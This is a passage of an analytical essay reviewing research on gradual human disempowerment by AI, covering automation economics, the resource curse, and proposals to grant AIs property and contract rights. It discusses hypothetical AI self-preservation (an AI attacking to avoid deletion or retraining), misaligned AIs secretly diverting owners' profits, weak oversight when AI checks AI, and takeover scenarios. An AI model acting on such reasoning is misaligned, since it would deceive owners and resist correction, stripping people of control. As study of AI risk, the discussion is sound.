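*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to culture and the state. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over all three as AI replaces human participation, without any seizure of power. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. They think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because no economy or state has ever managed without human labour.

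In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore supply most of the work and most of the demand. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI could take over those other tasks too. It also has advantages unrelated to ability, since companies can copy it in minutes and don't have to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for it. People may even stop competing for some jobs before AI outcompetes them. If students expect AI to do most translation in ten years, fewer of them will train as translators, which will give companies another reason to use AI.

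Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, perhaps on government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might be almost free while food was unaffordable. In a simple model shown in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Early wage growth therefore wouldn't show that people were safe.

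The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so customs that destroyed their communities tended to die out too, which limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most cultural material. An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can survive in AI models after its makers have tried to remove it. But people first spread it because they found it funny or alarming, so this is still far from a culture without people.

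States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Historians have argued that governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing recruits. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A rentier state, funded by resource income instead of taxes on its people's work, depends less on its citizens and often listens to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used AI for its police and administration.

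History suggests that states look after people because they need them, but that can't be the only reason, since governments pay pensions to people who will never work again. Pensioners vote, though, and younger taxpayers expect to retire one day, so this support may still depend on human labour. No country has yet had to support a population in which almost nobody will work again.

### How losses spread

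Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a healthy state would repair a failing economy. Influence can be harmful as easily as helpful. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. Repairs can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Finally, there are reasons to use more AI everywhere, because firms want profits, states want to keep up with their rivals, and lonely people want someone to talk to.

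How bad this gets depends on how strongly one loss causes another. Suppose that people lose 10 points of economic influence, that every point lost in the economy costs them half a point in politics, and that every point lost in politics costs them another half a point in the economy. The total economic loss is then

10 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + …) ≈ 13.3 points.

If each point of influence that people lose in one institution causes a much smaller loss elsewhere, the damage spreads but soon stops, whereas if it causes the loss of a full point, the damage continues until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which influence flows between institutions, but they don't estimate how strong any of them is, so we can't tell from their argument which outcome to expect.

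The conference version of the paper, *Position*, is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer now than in early 2025, but faster progress makes it less certain that any disempowerment would be gradual.

### Why firms might not check their AI

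Critch's boards stop checking their AI because it slows them down. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model of this kind of decision. Every task in it has a cost of automation and a cost of checking. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows. Checking still takes experienced people, and its cost is

cost of checking = wage × time until mistakes show ÷ experience.

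The delay matters because the person who approved the work remains responsible until the result is known. A programmer can find out in seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth buying. Experience helps because experts can often tell early that something is wrong.

A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, and it checks the result only if the check fits its budget. For example, with a wage of 100, experience of 10 and a budget of 20, the firm can afford to check any work whose mistakes show within two months. Tasks that are cheap to automate but take longer to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

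A firm may use AI for these tasks anyway, because other people bear some of the damage. Suppose that checking a job costs $10, that one unchecked job in a hundred goes wrong, and that each failure costs the firm $500 and everybody else $5,000. Skipping the check saves the firm $10 and costs it $5 on average, so the firm gains $5 per job, while everybody else loses an average of $50. A competitor that checked every job would have higher costs and might go out of business. If the law made firms pay for all the damage they caused, skipping a $10 check would cost a firm $55 on average, so firms would check.

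Catalini and colleagues calculate the amount of harmful AI work as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work.

If an AI's alignment is 0.9, 10% of the work that firms don't check is harmful. When firms check 60% of 1,000 units of work, 40 units are harmful. If the amount of work grows tenfold and firms can check only 30% of it, the harmful amount rises to 700 units, although the AI is no less aligned than before. The harmful work looks fine at first and may even count towards GDP.

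The model also predicts that checking will get harder as AI takes over routine work, because people gain the experience they need for checking by doing that work. If people spend half their time on routine work and experience fades by 5% a year, the stock of experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. If AI takes over half of that work, the stock falls to 5 and every check costs twice as much. The firm in the earlier example can then check only work whose mistakes show up within one month. Training in realistic simulations could replace the lost practice, but someone would have to pay for it.

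Using one AI to check another is much cheaper, but two systems with similar training may miss the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues assume this problem is severe, and their model doesn't measure it. They also take wages and checking budgets as given, but in a real economy a series of expensive failures would lead customers and insurers to demand more checking. They themselves expect firms that can vouch for their AI's work to have a valuable advantage. Competition could therefore reward careful firms where buyers can identify them, so the researchers' warning applies best where buyers can't, or where the victims aren't customers.

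### How much of the chain has evidence behind it

Some parts of the chain rest on data, some on models and some only on stories.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI replaces junior workers | Data: Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI |
| Firms use AI they can't afford to check | A model with fixed wages and checking budgets |
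| Wages rise and then collapse | A simple model of full automation |
| States neglect people they don't need | History, and an analogy with rentier states |
| Losses in the economy, culture and politics feed each other | Historical examples, with no estimate of their strength |
| Automated firms trade mainly with each other | The stories by Alexander and Critch |
| Owners can't make their firms stop | Critch's story, which Christiano disputes |
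| Firms use up what people need to live | Critch's story |

There is less evidence for the worse outcomes. Even the fall in young people's employment shows only that some firms are replacing workers, which firms have done many times before while still serving their customers.

Critch has become more pessimistic. In the 2021 discussion, he put the chance of a race between cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single actor taking over the world at most at about 3%. By 2024, according to a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he saw a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI after artificial general intelligence arrived and die out as a result. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. These numbers are his personal judgements, and nobody can calculate them from the story.

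Better statistics could test some of the steps long before then. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. In Critch's story, if a production web were forming, automated firms would make a growing share of their sales to other automated firms, and less and less of what they made would ever reach a person.

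## The view that a few people, not AI, would end up in charge

Even if automated firms did most of their business with each other, somebody would still own them, and today the owners are people. Tom Davidson builds on this fact in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that human labour might lose its value, but he thinks this would make a small number of people extremely powerful while humanity as a whole stayed in charge.

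### Who gets the income when machines do the work

Suppose that an economy produces $100 of income, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to the owners of land, buildings and machines. AI then takes over all the work. Davidson considers three possibilities:

- AIs earn no wages. The whole $100 then goes to owners.
- AIs earn wages, but competition pushes those wages down to the cost of running them. Companies can build more computers quickly, so they keep adding AI workers until one more would barely pay for its own chips and electricity. That money goes to chip makers and power companies, which people own.
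- AIs earn high wages. Governments can then tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Even at exactly 50%, AIs would keep $30 and people would get $70.

The tax is the weakest part of the argument, because a large share of income doesn't guarantee a large share of wealth. If people spent $60 of their $70 and AIs saved all of their $30, AIs would make three-quarters of the new investment. They could eventually own most of the economy unless people saved more or raised the tax. Davidson also questions why AIs would own anything. Like Christiano, he points out that competition doesn't require it, since a fully automated firm can still pass its profits to human owners.

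"People" here means people with capital, and most households live on wages. A household might earn $50,000 from work and $2,000 from savings. If AI wipes out the wages and a boom multiplies investment income by ten, the household's income falls by more than 60%, to $20,000. An investor who received $2 million would receive $20 million. Davidson says his argument points towards this kind of concentration. One remedy he suggests is for the state to give everyone a sum raised from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that doesn't depend on a new government decision every year.

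He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states could lose control as well. Like Shulman, he thinks honest AI advisers would warn them in time. These leaders also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate.

### How the owners might lose too

Davidson also wrote the best case he could against his own view. In it, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular uses. The AIs don't seek power, but they are misaligned, and people who refuse to use them fall behind. In the end, an owner has to use AIs that divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own ends and hand over the rest.

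Owners might accept such a deal because it would leave them richer than a loyal AI would. Suppose an owner has $100. A loyal but slow AI would turn it into $105 within a year. A disloyal AI would make a profit of $600, keep $594 and give the owner $6, leaving the owner with $106. If every owner chose the disloyal AI, people's share of all wealth would fall from 100% to about 15% in a year, even though each of them would be richer.

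The owners might fail to work together to stop this. People who profit from the arrangement would adopt beliefs that excuse it, and companies would sell them AI that plays down the problem. Governments would struggle to check each other's systems because an inspector would need to see the other country's training data and code, and that country would fear the inspector was a spy.

Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he expects people in such a world to live much longer. They could also have millions of AI researchers work on alignment. He therefore thinks moderate misalignment would be unstable, because the AIs would either be aligned enough to help fix the problem or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

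### Why owning shares might not be enough

Jan Kulveit, the first author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, replied in a comment on Davidson's essay. He summed up the optimistic case as everyone owning index funds, which hold shares in every large listed company, while the state taxes AI. He doubted both parts.

During a fast transition, the companies that end up with most of the wealth may not be in the index. Another commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so good advice from an AI wouldn't have helped them. But someone else replied that such rules restrict AIs at least as much as people, so the gains go to the few investors the law allows. This objection therefore supports Davidson's prediction that wealth would concentrate among people.

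Kulveit also argues that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people in Britain or America tend to overestimate how secure it is. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, when property already depends entirely on the state. The reply was that wages limit the damage. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry, and in an economy without wages, everybody would be in the pensioner's position.

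Formal ownership might also come to mean very little. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in taxation and could spend the revenue, but the present King has neither power. Kulveit thinks people could end up like the King, with AI systems earning money in their name. One reader objected that English kings hardly lost their power gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. If that is the right comparison, people would lose control in a fight, as in the more familiar story of violent takeover.

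Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit expects it to serve the institution. Officials would then approve whatever it proposed, and nobody in particular would be in charge. He thinks an AI that obeyed the president personally would move the country toward dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why leaders who saw their influence shrinking wouldn't change the AI's goals.

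### The intelligence curse

Neither of them expects ordinary people to keep much power automatically. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain why the powerful might stop looking after ordinary people. They argue that states and firms care about people for two reasons: people make them money, and people can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. A technology company offers free meals and laundry because its programmers could leave for a competitor.

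AI that can do everybody's job removes the first reason. Drago and Laine compare it to oil, which also takes a lot of capital to exploit, has few owners, and makes money without most citizens' help. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to behave like rentier states and neglect their people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

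They think AI could be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people as soldiers and officials. AI keeps improving and could replace soldiers and officials too. Governments might also hesitate to tax AI companies heavily enough to fund a basic income, for fear of falling behind other countries.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply a share as large as oil does in those countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. But Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world, so a large share would show only that a government had stopped needing its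 workers, not how it treated them.

Laine had made part of the argument earlier, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Talent is hard to buy at present because gifted people are rare, investors often fail to recognise them, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. But anyone with enough computers could copy a gifted AI. Rich people could then turn money directly into results, and poor people could no longer become powerful by being unusually good at something. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which a family is powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. They doubt that politics would reduce this inequality, and cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, revolution, the collapse of states and plagues.

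In their best case, the world resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position in society. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy that rules everyone else.

### What oil states show

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes governments neglect or oppress their people. Ross (2013) reviews this research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and finds strong evidence that oil has at least three harmful effects. It seems to increase some kinds of corruption, make violent conflict more likely to break out in low- and middle-income countries, and help dictatorships last. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross found no country with high oil and gas income that had successfully become democratic since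 1960.

Taxes may be part of the explanation, because people who pay them want to know where the money goes. In a field experiment in Indonesia's Blora district, people kept a closer watch on officials after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall revenue. This fits the intelligence curse well, since a citizen with no wages and no tax bill might watch the government less closely.

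Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most of these studies compare different countries over fairly short periods. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that also make them undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries for much longer and found no link between relying on resources and authoritarian rule. Many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy. Ross and a co-author answered that oil began to protect dictators only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. When they allowed for a change after 1980, the same data showed the harmful effect.

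If they are right, it matters who receives the money first. Private companies own the leading AI systems, so a government would have to tax their profits instead of collecting them directly. Ross describes a study of five former Soviet states in which oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Private ownership of AI might protect institutions in the same way, though it would also leave more of the money and influence with the owners.

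Existing institutions also matter. Masi and colleagues (2024) find that income from concentrated resources such as oil weakens a state's ability to raise taxes, except where institutions limit what the government can do. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found evidence of a political curse when they ignored earlier institutions that promote democracy. Swenson and Schmoll write in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's politics have changed little since its enormous oil discovery. Brooks and Kurtz judge in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

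The research on oil gives established democracies some reason for hope. Ross calls oil's effect on them ambiguous, partly because so few oil-rich democracies exist to study. But no oil state has ever been able to do without human workers, soldiers and officials, so even complete data on oil couldn't show what would happen in a state that could.

Some oil-rich dictators also treat their people generously. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

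Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Rulers with oil money spend it on the public when an organised mass movement threatens the central government, as happened in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Oil states that faced such a movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that didn't. Eibl and Hertog also think many earlier studies made oil states look worse than they were by comparing them with countries of equal GDP, even though oil had raised the oil states' GDP.

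Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog on why oil-rich rulers usually neglect their people. In Oman, an exception, people got clinics and schools because their rulers were afraid of them. That offers little comfort about AI, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have much less to fear.

### How an economy could fall into a few hands

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) combines these pieces into one scenario. He presents it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome. He thinks people worry so much about whether humans can control AI that they overlook the question of who will control those humans.

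The scenario begins with governments that want economic growth and fear losing to China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, limit competition between them and protect their secrets. State support lets the companies borrow cheaply and buy power suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it absorbs more and more of the economy.

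AI companies could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on staff and replaces them with AI for $2 million. Going back to human staff would cost $13 million a year, because recruiting and training them would add $3 million to the old wage bill. The AI supplier can therefore raise its price to almost $13 million, which is more than the firm paid its staff. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

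The supplier could do this only if the firm could not buy from anyone else. If several companies sold equally good AI, the price would stay near $2 million. Carvalho acknowledges that the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and openly available Chinese model, made this better outcome more likely. But companies that build products on top of AI could still become dominant, much as Google and Amazon did on top of the internet.

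Economic power would then become political power. As people lost their jobs, income tax receipts would fall while more people needed support. The government would have to bargain with the AI companies over taxes, which would give the companies a say in public spending. They could also punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI.

The next part of the argument, which doesn't depend on monopoly, is that with AI and robots the rich might need nobody else. Carvalho notes that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent strikes and revolts. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food. But a family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would then cook, clean and farm the family's land. The factory used to generate taxes on wages, profits and sales. After the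 conversion, the family would sell nothing and employ nobody, so there would be very little to tax.

Carvalho concludes that the elite would have no incentive to support a basic income and, in the extreme case, might let everyone else die. The elite may be less united and less ruthless than Carvalho assumes. Very rich owners could easily afford to support everyone, so a few generous ones would be enough to prevent starvation. People would still depend on charity, though, and the donors could attach conditions or change their minds.

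### When rule by owners becomes rule by AI

An owner who controls all the machines can be cruel, but still needs air, water and food, and probably wants them for family and friends too. No such person would control Critch's firms, which use up the oxygen. Human rulers can also change their minds, quarrel with each other and die. Most people would have no say in either outcome, so the two might feel the same at first, but under human rulers somebody could still give orders that the machines obey.

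That difference disappears if owners can't check what their AI does for them. Suppose an owner's AI runs her companies, reports on their performance and chooses their auditors. She can dismiss it at any time, but she has no way to tell whether she should. If it diverts most of the profits, as in Davidson's story, she remains the richest person in the world on paper while the AI decides how the economy's resources are used.

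One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thinks owners would lose control of AI almost immediately. The reader argues that an AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, and that companies are building ever smarter systems without understanding how they work inside. If so, there would be no period in which a few people ruled through obedient machines. Drago and Laine's scenario therefore depends on owners learning to control AI before it can do everybody's work.

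A period of rule by owners could also make a later takeover by AI easier. Today, any of a large company's thousands of employees might notice an AI system misusing the company, or refuse to help it. In a fully automated company, the system would have to deceive only the owner. On the other hand, a handful of owners who did notice could agree to shut their systems down more easily than millions of people could, provided they had kept a way to do so that didn't rely on the AI.

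## The view that trade and property law would hold AI in check

Being able to switch an AI off can be dangerous, because an AI that expects to be switched off has a reason to attack first. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that the law should therefore let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. These rights are meant to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

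### Why both sides might attack first

At present an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner can retrain or delete it. Suppose a company's AI has goals that overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company will want to switch. A misaligned AI that can think strategically will expect this, and it has a reason to resist because it can't pursue its goal once it has been deleted. The police and the government would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so whichever side attacks has a reason to try to win permanently.

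Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with made-up payoffs. For humans, "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from getting in its way. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

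The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans also do better by attacking in both cases. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

The game treats humanity as one player and AIs as another, and it assumes that attacking is easier than defending. It applies only to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of beating humanity but could lose. People can simply control weaker AIs and could not threaten much stronger ones.

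Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be deleted, but a law against deleting AIs might. If such a law gave an obedient AI 1,500 instead of nothing, and left the humans who exploit it with 3,500 instead of 5,000, the AI would rather obey than fight. But no such law works if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it, and an AI that people ignore does best by attacking. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that costs them money, especially if they expected the AI to become more dangerous later.

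### How trade could change the game

Trade can make both sides better off. If a seller values some goods at 1, and a buyer who values them at 6 pays 3 for them, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Without courts, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, so the seller wouldn't deliver them. A contract solves this because the seller can sue. An AI with contract rights could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time and use that time for its own goal.

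No court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But the gains from small contracts can add up. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. Since an attack ends all trade, both sides do better by keeping the peace.

Contract rights would be useless to an AI if its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, so it needs property rights too. It also needs the right to sue for damage, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have all these rights. They would not give AIs the right to privacy or the right to improve or copy themselves, because an AI could use those rights to become much stronger without people noticing.

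The calculation ignores that a payoff today is usually worth more than the same payoff later. Salib and Goldstein write that including this would, in general, just require more trades, but that isn't always true. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. Trading is better only if the loss stays below 0.06% per trade. That is plausible if humans and AIs make thousands of trades a day, but not if they make one large deal a year.

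In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned by trading. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits, so only the prospect of losing future trades would restrain it. Years of honest trade would do little to protect people if an AI could see that they would soon have nothing left to sell.

Even when trade is worth more than war, each side has to believe that the other will keep the peace. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one in six chance is enough. This is why Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs rights while they are still weak. People could make more money by forcing weak AIs to work for nothing, so giving up that money would be good evidence that people meant to cooperate.

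There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these cases could hurt each other, and both had something to sell. People might one day be unable to hurt an AI or sell it anything.

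### When human work is worth little

Salib and Goldstein agree that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer AIs. AIs might buy land and materials from people, but only until they had bought everything they wanted. After that, peace would depend on AIs needing human work.

People may stay better than AI at a few tasks, such as delicate work with their hands, though Salib and Goldstein don't expect this to last. Their argument relies more on comparative advantage, which can make it worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers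 so that it could use more of its computing power to find primes.

An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, hiring people makes sense, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it, because they need it for food and heating. The AI would then do better to maintain its own computers, take over the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might solve its energy problem by building fusion reactors and then run short of chips instead. That could happen, but people's safety would then depend on which resource ran out first.

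Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Suppose a repair takes an hour of a person's time, or an hour of chip time if an AI does it with a robot. If the AI could earn $50 by using the chip for something else, it would pay a person up to $50 for the repair. If chips became so plentiful that an hour of chip time earned only $1, it would pay at most $1. Hiring the person would still benefit both sides, but nobody could live on the pay. The AI would also lose very little by ending the arrangement, and it might gain a lot by seizing the person's land.

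Salib and Goldstein expect the opposite, because a more capable AI can do more with each chip and so gives up more when it uses one for repairs. This is true if chips stay scarce, but companies have a strong incentive to build more of them. As a second defence, Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring AIs from war with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if they attacked. This would hurt AIs much more than it would hurt people.

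### Why the strong might protect everyone's property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs could have a reason to respect human property even if human work were worthless. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody else would worry about being next. People who fear losing what they earn also stop working and investing.

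Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russian industry and took food from peasants between 1918 and 1921. In an interview on episode 48 of the podcast *AXRP*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't explain the whole decline.

In one possible future, people own property but do no work, and AIs range from weak to very strong. The weak AIs still have jobs but expect newer models to replace them. If the strong AIs took people's property because people were useless, the weak ones could expect the same treatment later, so they would object. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if the strongest AIs did 60% of the work and never expected to become obsolete. Assadi replied that a seizure might still frighten the AIs doing the other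 40%, and that they might strike or demand higher pay.

A small risk of losing everything would make a seizure unprofitable. Suppose the strongest AIs own 60% of all wealth and people own 6%. Taking everything people own would raise the AIs' share to 66%, but it wouldn't be worth it if it raised their chance of losing everything by more than about 9 percentage points. If people owned only 0.6%, an added risk of 1 percentage point would be enough to deter the AIs. But other AIs might not be very alarmed by such a small theft.

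Assadi also thinks property rights for AIs would encourage companies to solve alignment. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building AIs that wanted to pay it back. Filan objected that a company able to build such AIs could also make them do anything else it wanted, so nobody would need the rights. Assadi answered that the rule would at least discourage companies from building AIs they couldn't align. Even if the first AIs were loyal, the values of later generations might drift, and people would then need property law to protect them.

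### One dominant AI, or many that stand together

A single AI that could run an entire economy by itself would have no reason to worry about strikes or whose property might be taken next. Assadi accepts that property rights wouldn't stop it. Salib and Goldstein say the same about AIs strong enough to overpower humanity with little loss to themselves. They add that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because it would need to win before people could destroy anything it wanted.

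In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of an AI improving its own software explosively at 5–10%. This would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. He thinks there is about an even chance that this has been happening recently. But companies have also been adding chips and data, and an explosion would leave no time to make many more chips. The estimate is his own judgement, and he describes the data behind it as extremely noisy.

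Many AIs could also agree to respect each other's property but not people's. Assadi doubts that they could cooperate so well. He argues that they would have reasons to hide their abilities from each other and would struggle to prove that they would keep their promises. Showing each other their code wouldn't be enough, because neural networks are very hard to interpret. He also notes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach and still doesn't rob him. But the same courts and police protect both Amazon and the ice-cream seller, and AIs might not keep such courts for people.

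Filan compared people's future position to that of animals. Pigs don't want to die, but people kill them anyway, without worrying that a smarter species might copy their behaviour. Assadi replied on AXRP that animals can't understand an offer and don't follow rules against killing. He argued that people can understand offers and follow such rules, so they could keep trading in simple ways even if AIs cooperated in ways no human could understand. He also thinks AIs would be much more aware than people have been that something smarter might come after them.

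Slavery is a harder case for Assadi. Before the American Civil War, the law protected the property of white citizens while treating enslaved people as property. Slaveholders didn't conclude that they would lose their own rights next, because the law drew a clear line between the two groups. The line between people and software is at least as clear. Assadi thinks AIs would be more likely to unite along that line if people denied them rights. He mentions Haiti, where the former slaves' leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

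A few seizures might also be enough to destroy the system. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing something from people, and that others might follow once one had broken the rule. With 200 AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would seize something is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but hoped that AIs would police each other because they would all have an interest in keeping the rule.

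### Settlers who took land instead of trading

European settlers often traded with the peoples they met, but they also took an enormous amount of land by force. Assadi replies that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule. In the interview, he also tells a story in which the Mongols, when they conquered China, planned to kill the population and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

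These examples support Salib and Goldstein better than they support Assadi. The Mongols spared Chinese farmers because living farmers could pay taxes. Assadi needs cases in which conquerors respected the property of people whose labour they didn't need. Settlers in North America, who mostly wanted land and had much less use for the labour of the people living on it, took most of the continent.

Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from the settlers' point of view. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest. The Cherokees did adopt modern farming, along with a government modelled on the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and under President Andrew Jackson the government broke its treaties and forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi thinks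 this hurt the United States, because other tribes had less reason to trust its promises and the wars with them got worse.

Even if he is right about the cost, the United States kept the land, and its own citizens went on investing. Jefferson's plan isn't very reassuring either. When Filan asked about it, Assadi agreed that it involved partial expropriation through partly forced sales, and called it economically rational but not necessarily just. An AI that treated people the way Jefferson planned to treat the Cherokees might leave them with a tenth of their land.

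Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and the Europeans who arrived around 1800 had an enormous technological advantage over the Tasmanians. He says the Tasmanians had no central authority for the British to negotiate with. Colonists killed many Tasmanians, and the colonial authorities removed most of the survivors from their land.

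He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, outside any human legal system. They would be safer if AIs developed gradually and worked, traded and owned property alongside people from the start. But sharing a legal system didn't save the Cherokees once the government stopped enforcing the law, even though they had treaties, farms and a written constitution, and had won a case in the US Supreme Court in 1832.

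### How much people would still own

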